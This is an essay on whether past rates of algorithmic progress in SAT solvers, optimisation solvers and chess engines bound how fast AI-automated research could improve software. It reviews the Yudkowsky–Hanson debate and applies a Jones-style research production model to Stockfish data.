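# Does the human pace of past software progress limit AI-driven software progress?

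## Solvers, chess engines and how their progress is measured

Algorithmic progress is improvement in software rather than hardware, so that a newer program reaches the same result with less computation. Researchers have tracked it for decades in a few areas of computing, notably programs that solve logic and planning problems and programs that play chess. Their measurements have since become evidence in a debate about artificial intelligence. If other software has improved at a steady rate for a long time, AI software may do the same, even once AI systems do much of the research. The objection is that people did the earlier research and the number of researchers grew slowly, so the past rate of progress may reflect that slow growth more than anything about software.

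### What the programs do

A SAT (Boolean satisfiability) solver takes a formula built from statements that can be true or false and decides whether any combination of values makes the whole formula true. For example, a formula might require "A or B", "not A or C", and "not B or not C". Setting A and C true and B false satisfies all three. With n statements there are 2ⁿ combinations, which is too many to try when a formula has hundreds of statements, so better solvers are those that can rule out more combinations without trying them. Early solvers tried a value, followed its consequences and backed up when they hit a contradiction. From the late 1990s, the leading solvers also stored a new rule after each contradiction to avoid running into the same contradiction again. Engineers use SAT solvers to verify hardware and software, among other things.

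A mixed integer programming solver looks for the plan that minimises or maximises a quantity such as cost, subject to linear limits, where some of the variables must be whole numbers (for example, 1 if a depot is open and 0 if it is closed). Without the whole-number requirement, the problem is a linear program, which is much easier to solve. The solver typically solves that easier version first, splits the problem in two at a variable that should be whole but came out fractional, and discards any branch that cannot improve on the best plan found so far. By the end of the 1990s, according to *Operational Research* (2023), researchers routinely solved practical problems with thousands of variables to proven optimality, though nobody has a method that is fast on every problem.

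A chess engine searches the tree of possible moves and replies, scores the positions at the ends of the branches, and picks the move with the best outcome it can force. Rating lists give engines' strength in Elo points, based on thousands of games between them. Only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. Under the standard formula, a player rated d points above its opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half a win. A 50-point lead gives an expected score of 57%, a 200-point lead 76%, and a 400-point lead 91%.

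### Separating software from hardware

A solver of 2019 on a computer of 2019 is far faster than a solver of 1999 on a computer of 1999, and the comparison says nothing about which half of the pair deserves the credit. The remedy is to swap the halves. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, did this literally: they collected old computers from friends and colleagues, got three modern SAT solvers running on a 1999 Pentium III, and ran three old solvers on a machine from 2019. Every solver had 900 seconds for each of the same 200 problems. The average number solved per solver was:

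| | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New software on the old machine solved 94 problems, while old software on the new machine solved 80. If each side uses its best solver for each problem, both solve 124. Twenty years of better software therefore helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware, at least on a problem set that the researchers had chosen so that old solvers had a chance of solving the problems.

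The table also shows why hardware and software gains cannot be separated cleanly, because the effect of better software depends on the machine. It added 41 problems on the old machine and 111 on the new one. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 SAT Race, solved the most problems on the modern machine but the fewest of the three modern solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect it was tuned for modern hardware. Separating the gains is even harder for optimisation solvers, because the newest ones will not run on old computers. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, therefore estimated the hardware gain by running one old program, version 7 of the commercial solver CPLEX, on a Pentium III and on a recent desktop chip. The new chip was 21 times faster on average, ranging from 16 to 47 times depending on the problem.

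### The 2013 survey

Katja Grace, then a visiting researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies advanced AI, brought the scattered measurements together in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013). The paper covered SAT solvers, chess and Go programs, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, mixed integer programming and machine learning. Where she could separate software gains from hardware gains, the software gains were 50–100% as large. Chess programs had gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades, with about half of that due to faster machines. Some mixed integer solvers had roughly doubled in speed every year on fixed hardware. Go programs had improved by about one handicap stone a year. The record for factoring had grown by 5.5 digits a year, but the computing time used to set the records had also grown ten-thousand-fold,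 so the software share is unknown.

Grace's summary gives gains of 5–15% a year for SAT, the range others repeat, but her tables include higher figures. On industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011, the best solving time fell by 19% a year overall, or 13% a year in the first two-year interval and 36% in the second. On randomly generated problems, it fell by 12% a year at the easier end of each batch and 29% at the harder end. The competition changed its machines before 2011, although Grace doubts that this accounts for the faster second interval.

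Grace describes the overall pattern as "a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years". In the debate about AI, smooth progress means many small steps, none of them worth several years of the earlier trend. Chess very nearly meets that standard. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate, but it did find one equal to four years, in 2008. That year, a new version of the engine Rybka took the lead at the same time as the association moved to faster machines. The faster machines explain only part of the jump, since Grace found large jumps at about the same time on two other rating lists that had not changed their hardware.

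Averaging accounts for some of the smoothness elsewhere. Among the 189 repeated SAT problems in Grace's data, two years of progress cut the solving time of some to almost nothing and left others nearly unchanged, while a few took two to ten times longer. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that mixed integer solvers doubled in speed every 13 months over 21 years, but notes that the curve is smooth partly because it pools many problems of varying difficulty. Even in the pooled figures, some versions of these solvers brought more than five times as much progress as others.

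### Selection and units

Grace warns that the problems people write about may be the ones where progress was unusually fast. She trusts retrospectives less than competitions, whose organisers set the test before anyone knows the result. Her SAT data illustrate the difference. The SAT researcher João Marques-Silva had collected problems to show how far solvers had come. One of them took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a speedup of about 16,000 times, though nobody recorded the hardware. No gain in the 2007–2011 competitions came close to that. Every solver from 1994 to 2008 failed on another problem in the same collection. Grace adds that whatever is easy to measure probably improves faster than the vaguer qualities people care about, so that most of her figures overstate progress in those qualities.

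Grace's other warning, about units, is more fundamental because it affects any claim that progress is steady. If a chess engine doubles in speed every year, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially. Its search depth grows by only a constant amount each year, since each further level of the tree takes about six times the computation, and its Elo rating rises roughly linearly. Its score against a fixed version of a rival engine levels off. At 50 Elo points a year, that score rises from 50% to 95% in ten years, then by only about five percentage points in the next ten. The same progress can therefore look explosive, steady or stagnant depending on the unit. To find out whether self-improvement would accelerate, Grace advises measuring output in the same unit as the inputs. She could seldom do this in her own survey because she had little data on inputs.

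### Measurements since 2013

Later work on optimisation solvers shows much slower progress than a doubling every year. Koch and colleagues compared the best solvers of about 2001 with the best of 2020 on the same computer. The software had become about 9 times faster on linear programs and about 50 times faster on mixed integer programs, while hardware had become about 20 times faster. Counted in doublings, software contributed roughly three quarters as much as hardware on linear programs and 130% as much on mixed integer programs, which is not far from Grace's range. But even the 50-fold gain, spread over just under two decades, amounts to one doubling about every three years.

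Much of the gap comes from how a test treats problems that the old program cannot finish. Koch's study had 149 problems that no old solver could solve within 24 hours but at least one new solver could, many of them within seconds. No finite speed-up describes that change, and Koch and colleagues point out that a tester can produce any factor by including more of these problems and allowing more time. They left these problems out of the average and say that it therefore considerably understates the progress. An earlier comparison they cite found a 68-fold gain between the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX, while doubling every year would have given about 65,000-fold. The old version solved only 15% of the problems before time ran out, so for most of them the test probably recorded only a minimum gain. At the other extreme, *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) repeats an estimate of 780,000-fold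 for 1991–2015. The yearly doubling is best taken as the top of a wide range.

The biases run in both directions. Developers have tuned recent solvers on the same benchmark collections that the studies use, which makes the new programs look better than they are. In both SAT and optimisation, the gains are concentrated on hard problems, while problems that were already quick to solve barely improved. According to Koch and colleagues, a better method typically first makes a problem solvable at all, software and hardware then speed it up together for some years, and after that only hardware helps. Average progress over hundreds of problems can be smooth even if each one starts with a sudden step. The gains have continued since 2020. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the total for mixed integer solvers since the early 2000s at three to six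 orders of magnitude, including hardware, and attributes it to decades of small improvements rather than any single technique.

For SAT, the fullest comparison on equal machines is the "SAT Museum" of Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution*. They patched competition winners going back to 1992 to run on modern computers, partly to rebut colleagues (Marques-Silva among them) who held that the field had seen no major breakthrough in close to two decades. On the 400 problems of the 2022 competition, a leading solver from 1997 solved 7, one from 2008 solved 190 and the 2021 winner solved 284. Biere co-wrote Kissat, one of the strongest current solvers, and so has a stake in the answer, but some of his results support the sceptics. The number of problems solved nearly doubled between the solvers of 2003 and 2005, from 77 to 148, then took another sixteen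 years to nearly double again. The measured progress also depends on the choice of problems. On the 100 problems of the 2002 competition, the 2005 solver solved 64 and the best solver of the 2020s only 80.

The newest results extend the record but do not give a rate of progress. Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025) report in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* that the winner of the main track solved 327 of 400 problems within 5,000 seconds each, ahead of rivals with 321 and 317. All three have Kissat in their names, and the rules require entrants to publish their code, so several teams appear to be making small changes to a shared design. In 2026 the winner, Kissat combined with a tool that exploits symmetries in the formula, solved 276, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026). The lower score is not a decline, because the organisers had moved to different machines and a different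 set of problems. The test also gets harder as solvers improve, since the SAT Competition asks each team for 20 new problems, at least half of them neither trivial for an old solver nor too hard for the team's own.

The examples so far cover only a handful of famous problems, and *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) is the most serious challenge to generalising from them. Sherry and Thompson used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, where a family is the set of methods that solve one underlying problem, such as sorting a list. About half the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. The median family gained 15% a year for inputs of a million items and 6% for inputs of a thousand. Improvements within a family were "large, but infrequent", with an average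 of 1.44 improvements after the first algorithm.

That pattern, the reverse of a smooth curve, comes from a different measure. Sherry and Thompson count the steps an algorithm needs in the worst case as its input grows, which changes only when somebody finds a fundamentally better method. Their measure therefore misses the tinkering that makes up most of a solver's yearly gain. Solvers also combine dozens of components, so a large improvement in one has a smaller effect on the whole. Their survey does undermine the idea that software in general has a characteristic rate of progress. Mixed integer solvers became well known because they improved so much, and a forecaster who had started from a randomly chosen textbook algorithm would have had an even chance of predicting almost no progress.

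### From solvers to AI

Grace collected her figures with AI in mind, reasoning that if intelligence becomes a matter of software, the way existing algorithms improve is a guide to how fast it will grow. If algorithms reliably become twice as good in six months to five years, one might expect an "intelligence explosion", a runaway improvement of AI by AI, to take six months to five years. The size of past jumps would also indicate how abrupt the change might be and whether one developer could get far ahead of the others. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) included her findings in its material on AI timelines, describing algorithmic improvements as "relatively incremental" and noting low confidence in the comparison with hardware. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* presented the solver record alongside its own measurements of AI software. *Algorithmic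 progress in language models* (2024) reviews the solver studies as background to its estimates and notes that some domains stagnate while others improve quickly.

People infer from this that AI software should keep getting more efficient at rates like those of solvers and engines, from some tens of per cent a year to a doubling each year. They also infer that it should improve in small steps, and that a jump on the scale of chess in 2008 is about the worst surprise to plan for. Both inferences assume that the patterns seen while people did the research will continue once AI does it, which Grace doubted in the introduction to her survey.

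## The argument, its premises and its authors

Grace's doubt concerns who will be doing the research. She expected superhuman AI systems to be more productive researchers than people, and mature AI to be valuable enough to attract far more investment. By then the population would also be larger and other technology better. Past rates of improvement are therefore, in Grace's words, "not necessarily strong indicators" of what happens after human-level AI. Other writers have made the same objection, usually while arguing for something else. Here it is in full, with "research effort" meaning whatever goes into improving software, such as researchers' time and test runs:

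1. While people did the research, research effort grew slowly and steadily.
2. The pace of software progress depends on research effort.
3. Automated researchers (AI systems that do work a human researcher would otherwise do) would make research effort grow much faster.
4. Nothing else would then hold progress to the old pace.

Therefore, the old pace is no upper bound on how fast software can improve once AI systems do the research.

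All four premises are empirical, but they need different kinds of evidence. Counts of developers, spending and test runs would settle whether effort grew slowly, if anyone had kept them. Grace points out that effort is hard to measure even for a chess program with a single author, since nobody knows how many hours the author spent or how many of the ideas came from other people. The claim that pace depends on effort is causal, so the best evidence is a comparison of fields or periods in which effort grew at different rates. Premise 3 is a forecast, which people can begin to check against AI systems that already do some research. Evidence against premise 4 would be any input that research needs and AI cannot multiply, such as experiment compute (the computation used to test ideas) or the time it takes for results to come in.

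The first premise makes the second harder to support. If effort hardly varied, the record contains little information about what happens when it does. The record is then a poor guide to a world of automated researchers, but nobody can use it to show that effort sets the pace either. Support for premise 2 has to come from cases where effort did change. If effort on solvers had varied widely while their progress stayed steady, there would be strong reason to doubt premise 2.

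The conclusion that the record sets no bound means only that someone who knows just the past pace cannot rule out a faster one. For that, premises 3 and 4 need only be real possibilities. A forecast that progress will exceed the old pace requires both to be true, and the extra effort must also outweigh any increase in the difficulty of finding improvements. A person could therefore accept the weaker claim and still expect solver progress to slow down, perhaps because developers have already found most of the good ideas. The forecast would also fail if a shortage of computers for testing kept AI-run research at the old pace. In that case, the new pace would match the historical curve only by coincidence, unless the same shortage had also produced that curve, as the economist Robin Hanson thinks it may have.

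### Rate, smoothness and total gain

People use the record of past software progress to set limits on how fast software improves, how smoothly it improves, and how much it can improve in total. The argument applies most directly to speed, since more effort is supposed to produce more improvements per year.

It has much less to do with smoothness. Suppose a program doubles in efficiency every two years through twenty improvements of about 3.5% each. If ten times the effort produced the improvements ten times as fast, efficiency would double about every ten weeks. Someone who tested the program once a year would see it become 32 times as efficient, where previously it had gained 41%, and might well call this a jump, even though each improvement would still be about 3.5%.

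Grace's treatment of jumps is consistent with this. She assumes that the number of people working on a problem stays roughly stable over a few years, so she looks for another cause when progress is jumpy. A jump like the one in chess in 2008 would then reflect an unusually good idea or a change of hardware. Adding researchers does not obviously make ideas bigger, although better researchers might find bigger ones. Otherwise, an abrupt change requires a sudden increase in effort, for instance if a company started a million automated researchers in the same week. Even then, the software would start to improve faster that week rather than jump. If automated researchers arrive gradually after years of weaker systems, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano expects, the change of pace will be gradual too.

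The argument implies almost nothing about the total gain. More effort gets a field to its ceiling sooner but doesn't raise the ceiling. For example, no number of researchers can make a chess engine play better than perfectly. The historical curves don't help much either, because a curve that is still rising shows only that the ceiling is above the current level.

### Good and Yudkowsky

The idea that machines might take over their own improvement goes back at least to a 1965 paper by I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that such a machine could design better machines than people can, and that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Yudkowsky, 2013,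 *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*).

Good's passage is premise 3 in an extreme form. It contains nothing about past rates of progress, and Good skips a step. If each generation is harder to design than the last, each machine may be able to design a better one without doing so any faster. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, later supplied the missing assumption that an increase in a system's intelligence must yield an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Good also assumed a more capable machine than he needed. As Yudkowsky says, a machine that is very good at computer science could start the process without surpassing humans at, for example, charming people.

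Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, argues that people with essentially the same kind of brain produced all recorded technological progress. They could use the gains from farming, science or computing for many things, but never to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons. A graph of progress over time therefore combines how hard the improvements were to find with how quickly humans could find them, and nobody has plotted the two separately.

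His main example is hardware. In 2001 he asked Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for extrapolating trends in computing, why one of Kurzweil's charts showed computers improving at the same rate before and after they became a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil answered that the trend would continue because of superintelligent machines. Yudkowsky thought this got the causes backwards. Chips improve because engineers work on them, so if the engineers become faster, chips should improve faster too.

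Yudkowsky illustrates this with a deliberately naive calculation. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and the researchers themselves then run on those computers. The first doubling takes 18 months, the next takes 9, the one after that 4.5, and the total never exceeds 36 months. If the upgrades are continuous instead, let s be the working time the researchers experience, in units that make computer speed equal to eˢ. They work at the speed of their computers, so ds/dt = eˢ. The solution is s = −ln(c − t), which becomes infinite at time t = c. With the 18-month figure, that happens after about 26 months. Yudkowsky does not believe these numbers, since physical limits would intervene, but he does believe that progress would be faster, with the old trend as a lower bound.

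The strong conclusion, that progress will exceed the old pace, depends on how quickly further improvements get harder. Kurzweil suggested on the spot that chips might become harder to improve at exactly the rate at which the researchers became smarter. Yudkowsky replies that this would be a strange coincidence, because the difficulty of making a better chip does not depend on who is trying. He adds that if difficulty rose along any regular curve steep enough to prevent an intelligence explosion, human engineers could not have achieved the exponential progress they did.

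The reply about coincidence is convincing, but the addition works only if human effort was constant. Yudkowsky himself notes that Intel put exponentially growing numbers of researcher-hours into its chips, and exponentially growing effort can produce exponential progress even when the problems are getting much harder. His partial answer is that computing power doubled faster than Intel's investment did. The chip figures cannot show whether software has a similarly favourable ratio, and that question is still open at this point in the argument.

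Yudkowsky takes his general lesson from economics. In 1976 Robert Lucas criticised economists for relying on the Phillips curve, a trade-off between unemployment and inflation that they had observed while the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When the Fed accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers changed their expectations and the curve shifted. Lucas concluded that to predict the effect of a new policy, economists had to model the behaviour that produced the old pattern. Yudkowsky wants the same for software. He would model chess ratings as a function of computing power and the total time engineers have spent improving the programs, rather than extrapolate the ratings over time. By his figures, Deep Rybka 3 was about 500 Elo points stronger than Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, on about a fifth of the computing power. That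 gain came from human work, so a model of it would need the amount of work as an input.

Yudkowsky also describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each time the team pulled a control rod out by a few inches, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. After the final pull it kept climbing, doubling every two minutes, because each neutron now led on average to 1.0006 further neutrons. Someone with only the earlier readings would have expected another plateau, but Fermi predicted the climb because he understood the mechanism. Yudkowsky says he does not mean this as an argument by analogy. It would be a poor one, since nobody has measured the corresponding number for AI research, but it does show that a long series of similar readings can give no sign of a coming change.

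### Hanson's case for ordinary history

Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had argued with Yudkowsky about this in a series of blog posts in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange; "foom" is their word for very rapid self-improvement. Hanson expected the world economy to enter a new period of growth in which it might double every week to month, so he was not defending the old pace as a ceiling. He imagined computers running copies of human minds, which would enormously increase the supply of skilled labour. He objected to the kind of evidence Yudkowsky wanted to use.

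In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson warns that it is far too easy to invent new abstractions, and that people should test them on familiar cases before applying them to distant ones. People have measured computer speeds and solver times for decades, but nobody has measured "difficulty" or "optimisation power". Hanson also appeals to psychological research on the "outside view". People who estimate how long a project will take by imagining its details are usually too optimistic, and they do better by asking how long similar projects took.

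One of Hanson's familiar cases is Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart explicitly planned to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Hanson thought this was a promising place for runaway self-improvement by a small group, if it was possible at all. Yet the tools did not seem to make the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson argues that useful tools require thousands of small insights, which normally accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

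Yudkowsky attributed the difference to what he called "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its inputs. Hanson answered that he was not sure he understood the term and did not see why AI systems would have a greater cumulative advantage than teams of people with good tools. Engelbart's case is limited evidence against premise 3, though, because he gave the same few people better equipment, while automated researchers would add to the number of researchers. His team also lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, so its research effort shrank at the point where the theory requires it to grow.

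Hanson's more serious challenge came in 2013, after he saw an early draft of Grace's survey on a mailing list that MIRI had set up to discuss Yudkowsky's report. In his post *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, he asks why software should improve at roughly the same rate as hardware. Large companies with huge research departments make the hardware, while many small groups that copy one another make the algorithms, so there is no obvious reason for the rates to match. After considering several explanations, he favours the idea that hardware determines the pace of both. On this account, there are always plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but researchers need computing power to explore them, so as computers improve, they can try more ideas and find some that work.

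If Hanson is right, premise 2 is wrong, or at least badly incomplete. The historical pace would reflect the growth of computing power, and a million automated researchers sharing the same computers might find little more than people would have found. Hanson himself concludes that there is "less prospect for self-improving algorithms making huge gains". This argument is better than a simple appeal to the trend because the mechanism it describes would still operate after AI took over the research.

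However, the coincidence that prompted it is weaker than it looked in 2013. In three of the examples Hanson quotes, software contributed about one and a half times as many orders of magnitude as hardware, but these are the kind of hand-picked cases that Grace warned about. About half of Sherry and Thompson's algorithm families barely improved, although researchers in those fields could buy the same computers as everyone else. Better hardware is evidently not enough to produce better algorithms, though it could still be necessary.

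Hanson later added a second way hardware could set the pace, which is that people may already have known better algorithms that would not work on smaller machines. In the experiment by Fichte and colleagues, the new SAT solvers' lead over the old ones shrank on the 1999 computer but did not disappear. Much of their advantage therefore depended on modern hardware, but far from all of it. The experiment does not test Hanson's original suggestion, because the developers of the new solvers had fast computers on which to find and test their ideas.

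He also predicted that if hardware drives software progress, progress should have slowed for sequential algorithms but not for parallel ones. By the mid-2000s, the speed at which a processor carries out one step after another had more or less stopped rising, while the number of operations that computers could do in parallel kept growing. Competition SAT solvers mostly work in sequence, and the comparison by Biere and colleagues gives his prediction some support, since it shows progress slowing sharply after 2005. But a shortage of good ideas or a test set whose remaining problems were very hard would produce the same slowdown.

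More recent versions of the argument address Hanson's point directly by assuming no new hardware. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought asks whether better AI software could keep supplying enough research effort to accelerate progress on a fixed stock of computers. If Hanson's mechanism is strong, this process should stall almost immediately, so this version of the claim is at least easier to refute.

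### What counts as a similar case

Yudkowsky argues that the outside view works for this year's Christmas shopping because this year's is much like last year's. It should work less well for something that differs from all the past cases more than they differ from one another. He also complains that everyone who takes the outside view picks a different set of past cases. Kurzweil chose the trend in computer speeds, Hanson chose the transitions to farming and industry, and one online commenter chose beliefs in the coming of a new world and put their success rate at zero. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a later reply, argues more narrowly that the research on project planning teaches people to correct for a known bias, and that this does not make trend extrapolation a general limit on what they should expect.

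These replies weaken the outside view as a source of precise forecasts, but they do not make Yudkowsky's alternative reliable. He concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and leave a great deal of room for error. He is more convincing on the weaker conclusion, that the record sets no bound, because Hanson also expects automated labour to push growth above past rates. But Hanson is right that the stronger conclusion, a forecast based on "faster engineers", requires first measuring how progress responds to effort.

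Some of Yudkowsky's own evidence shows why that measurement matters. He believes that science gains very little from adding scientists, and that the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, even though the number of scientists grew vastly. As a smaller example, he cites the 1999 internet chess match in which Kasparov beat a "World Team" of more than 50,000 participants. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which weakens the example considerably. If software research behaves the same way as science, multiplying the number of researchers would speed it up much less than premise 2 suggests.

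Yudkowsky considers several explanations. Problems may get harder about as fast as fields add people, or discoveries may have to come one after another, leaving extra people with nothing useful to do. He accepts that in either case, adding copies of an AI would help about as little as adding human scientists. He prefers to blame human institutions and slow human communication, which AI systems might avoid, but admits that the sociology of science is not his field. He also thinks that faster or better minds are worth more than additional ones. Faster thinking, unlike a larger workforce, would shorten a chain of dependent discoveries, at least where thinking is what takes the time.

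Researchers' speed is often not what limits progress. Yudkowsky suggests that doubling the speed of every astronomer would mostly make them twice as frustrated about the wait for telescopes. He argues that fields limited by equipment are unusual, because most laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep, and they would stay open if equipment were the bottleneck. This reasoning fits solver development poorly, since computers can run tests all night while the developers sleep. At the SAT Competition's time limit, a full run of its problems can take 23 days on a single processor. Developers can spread the run over many machines, but automated researchers with many more ideas to test would need many more machines, and premise 4 assumes they would not have to wait for them.

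## Why steady research effort can produce steady progress

Yudkowsky wanted a model of software progress that had people's work as an input. Economists already had one. Charles Jones, now at Stanford, proposed it in 1995 to explain how research raises the productivity of a whole economy, and others have since applied it to chips, crops, medicine and software. Written for software, the Jones law of motion is:

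growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

A is software efficiency. When A doubles, a program needs half as much computation to perform as well as before. The growth rate of A is its proportional gain per year, and I is research effort. The effort exponent λ (lambda) describes how strongly the growth rate responds to effort at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is below 1, doubling effort less than doubles the growth rate, which *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) attributes to duplicated work. The difficulty exponent β (beta) describes how quickly further gains get harder. If β is above zero, each 10% improvement takes more effort than the last. The constant θ (theta) makes the units match and reflects how easy the field is to improve in general.

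In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) fitted the law to a decade of data on Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. They measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran each day. They estimated λ at about 0.392 and β at about 0.476, so doubling the number of daily tests raises the growth rate by 31% (2^0.392 is 1.31), and each doubling of the engine's efficiency lowers it by 28%.

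The law applies only to a quantity A that should grow exponentially when effort does. Elo ratings rise roughly linearly, so they cannot be used directly as A. Erdil and colleagues instead count about 99 Elo points as one doubling of efficiency, based on how much stronger the engine becomes when it runs faster.

### From growing effort to a steady curve

Suppose that research effort grows at a constant rate n, and write g for the growth rate of A. Taking logarithms of both sides of the law gives

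ln g = ln θ − β · ln A + λ · ln I

The next step is to ask how each term changes over time. θ is constant, ln A rises at rate g, and ln I rises at rate n, so

rate of change of ln g = λ·n − β·g

Growing effort pushes the growth rate up by λ·n, while rising difficulty pulls it down by β·g. If g is high, the pull is stronger and g falls. If g is low, the push is stronger and g rises. It stops changing when the two are equal, which happens at

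g = (λ/β) · n = r · n

Software efficiency therefore settles into exponential growth at r times the growth rate of effort, where r is the returns to research. If effort grows by 10% a year and r is 2, efficiency eventually grows by 20% a year. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) describes r as the number of times output doubles for each doubling of cumulative input. The derivation assumes that the growth rate of effort, n, doesn't depend on software efficiency, A. If better AI software itself supplied the effort, n would depend on A, and progress could speed up or fade depending on r.

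In this result, each proportional gain is harder to find than the one before, but growing research effort offsets the difficulty, so progress looks steady. This doesn't require software to have a natural rate of improvement. If effort stopped growing, software's growth rate would start to fall and keep falling, though it would never quite reach zero.

Computer chips, the example Yudkowsky used, are the standard case. From the 1970s to the 2010s, the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year, doubling every two years. According to Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, the research effort behind this doubled roughly every decade, or about 7% a year, and by the end of the period the next doubling took 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Dividing 35 by 7 gives an r of about 5, or a β of 0.2 if λ is 1. If β had been zero, 18 times the effort would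 have made chips improve 18 times as fast.

A chart of transistor counts alone could not have shown this, because constant effort with a β of zero would produce the same straight line. With a β of zero, though, progress would not slow if the research workforce stopped growing.

The inputs behind a steady trend can also change without noticeably changing the trend. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Jones estimates that since the 1950s only about 0.3 percentage points of this came from population growth, the only source that can continue indefinitely in his model. Another 0.7 points came from a rising share of people doing research and 0.5 points from more years of schooling, neither of which can rise forever. Jones admits that these calculations are rough, but they show how growth can stay steady for a long time even when most of it comes from sources that can't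 last.

Growth can take a long time to slow to a sustainable rate. Jones calculates how long a growth rate of 2% takes to fall halfway to a sustainable 1%. It takes 14 years with a β of 3, roughly his figure for the US economy, and 203 years with the β of 0.2 estimated for chips. So when difficulty rises slowly, a field can stay above its sustainable rate for longer than anyone has kept records of software.

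Stockfish was probably in a transition of this kind, so its record is a poor example of settled growth, even though parts of it look regular. Its efficiency grew by 55% a year while the number of tests grew by only 23%. On the fitted exponents, 23% annual growth in effort supports long-run efficiency growth of just 19% a year (0.825 × 23). The law therefore implies that Stockfish's progress would have slowed even if testing had kept growing at the same rate. Jones's formula implies that efficiency growth would fall halfway to the long-run rate, to 37% a year, after a little over three years.

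Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply the same model to AI in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They treat the steady past rate of algorithmic progress as a reasonable benchmark for estimating the returns to research, but do not expect that rate to last if AI systems that improve AI push the field off its balanced path. They also do not assume that the exponents stay constant, which is prudent because the law is a convenient description that nobody has derived from how researchers find improvements.

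### A hundredfold rise in effort

The Stockfish estimates can illustrate what happens when effort jumps instead of growing gradually. Suppose efficiency is growing at 55% a year, and the number of tests rises a hundredfold overnight and stays there.

The growth rate is proportional to I^λ, so it immediately rises by a factor of 100^0.392, or about 6.1, from 55% to 334% a year. (These are continuous rates. A program growing at a continuous 55% becomes 1.73 times as efficient in a year.)

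Further gains get harder as efficiency, A, rises. The growth rate falls back to 55% once the difficulty term A^β has also risen by a factor of 6.1. This happens when A has risen by a factor of 6.1^(1/β), or equivalently 100^r. With r = 0.825, that factor is about 45.

To find how long that takes, it helps to follow A^β, which under the law rises in a straight line as long as effort is constant. Measured relative to its starting value, it rises by β × 334%, or 1.59, per year. It has to go from 1 to 6.1, a distance of 5.1, and 5.1 divided by 1.59 is 3.2 years. (If the 55% is the total gain over a year and not a continuous rate, the answer is four years, and the 45-fold gain is unchanged.)

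The same method gives the path if effort had stayed at its old level:

| Years after the jump | Efficiency, effort unchanged | Growth rate | Efficiency, effort × 100 | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 55% | 1 | 334% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 44% | 7.4 | 129% |
| 2 | 2.4 | 36% | 20 | 80% |
| 3.2 | 3.6 | 30% | 45 | 55% |
| 5 | 5.8 | 24% | 100 | 37% |
| 10 | 15 | 15% | 380 | 20% |

Both programs pass through the same levels of efficiency, but the one with more effort reaches each level 6.1 times sooner. Without the extra effort, the 45-fold gain would have taken 19 years. It would have taken seven years even if the old growth rate of 55% had continued.

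The burst is short because effort is no longer increasing. The growth rate halves within eight months and keeps falling after 3.2 years. Economists call this a level effect, meaning that the program ends up permanently ahead, by a factor that approaches 45, but does not keep growing faster. To hold the growth rate at 334%, effort would have to keep rising nearly sixtyfold every year. A single large addition to the workforce is therefore not enough for a lasting change of pace, and anyone who expects automated researchers to produce such a change has to explain why research effort would keep growing.

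All of these numbers are extrapolations far outside the data. The number of Stockfish tests grew gradually, and only eight- to tenfold, over the decade that the estimates cover. A hundredfold increase in tests is also not the same as a hundredfold increase in researchers. Statistical error alone, at two standard errors either way, means the initial speed-up could be anywhere from 3-fold to 13-fold, and the gain by the time growth returns to its old rate could be anywhere from 11-fold to 180-fold. These ranges still assume that the law holds under such a sudden increase and that no ceiling limits the gain. A 45-fold gain corresponds to about 540 Elo points, which a program already close to perfect play could not achieve.

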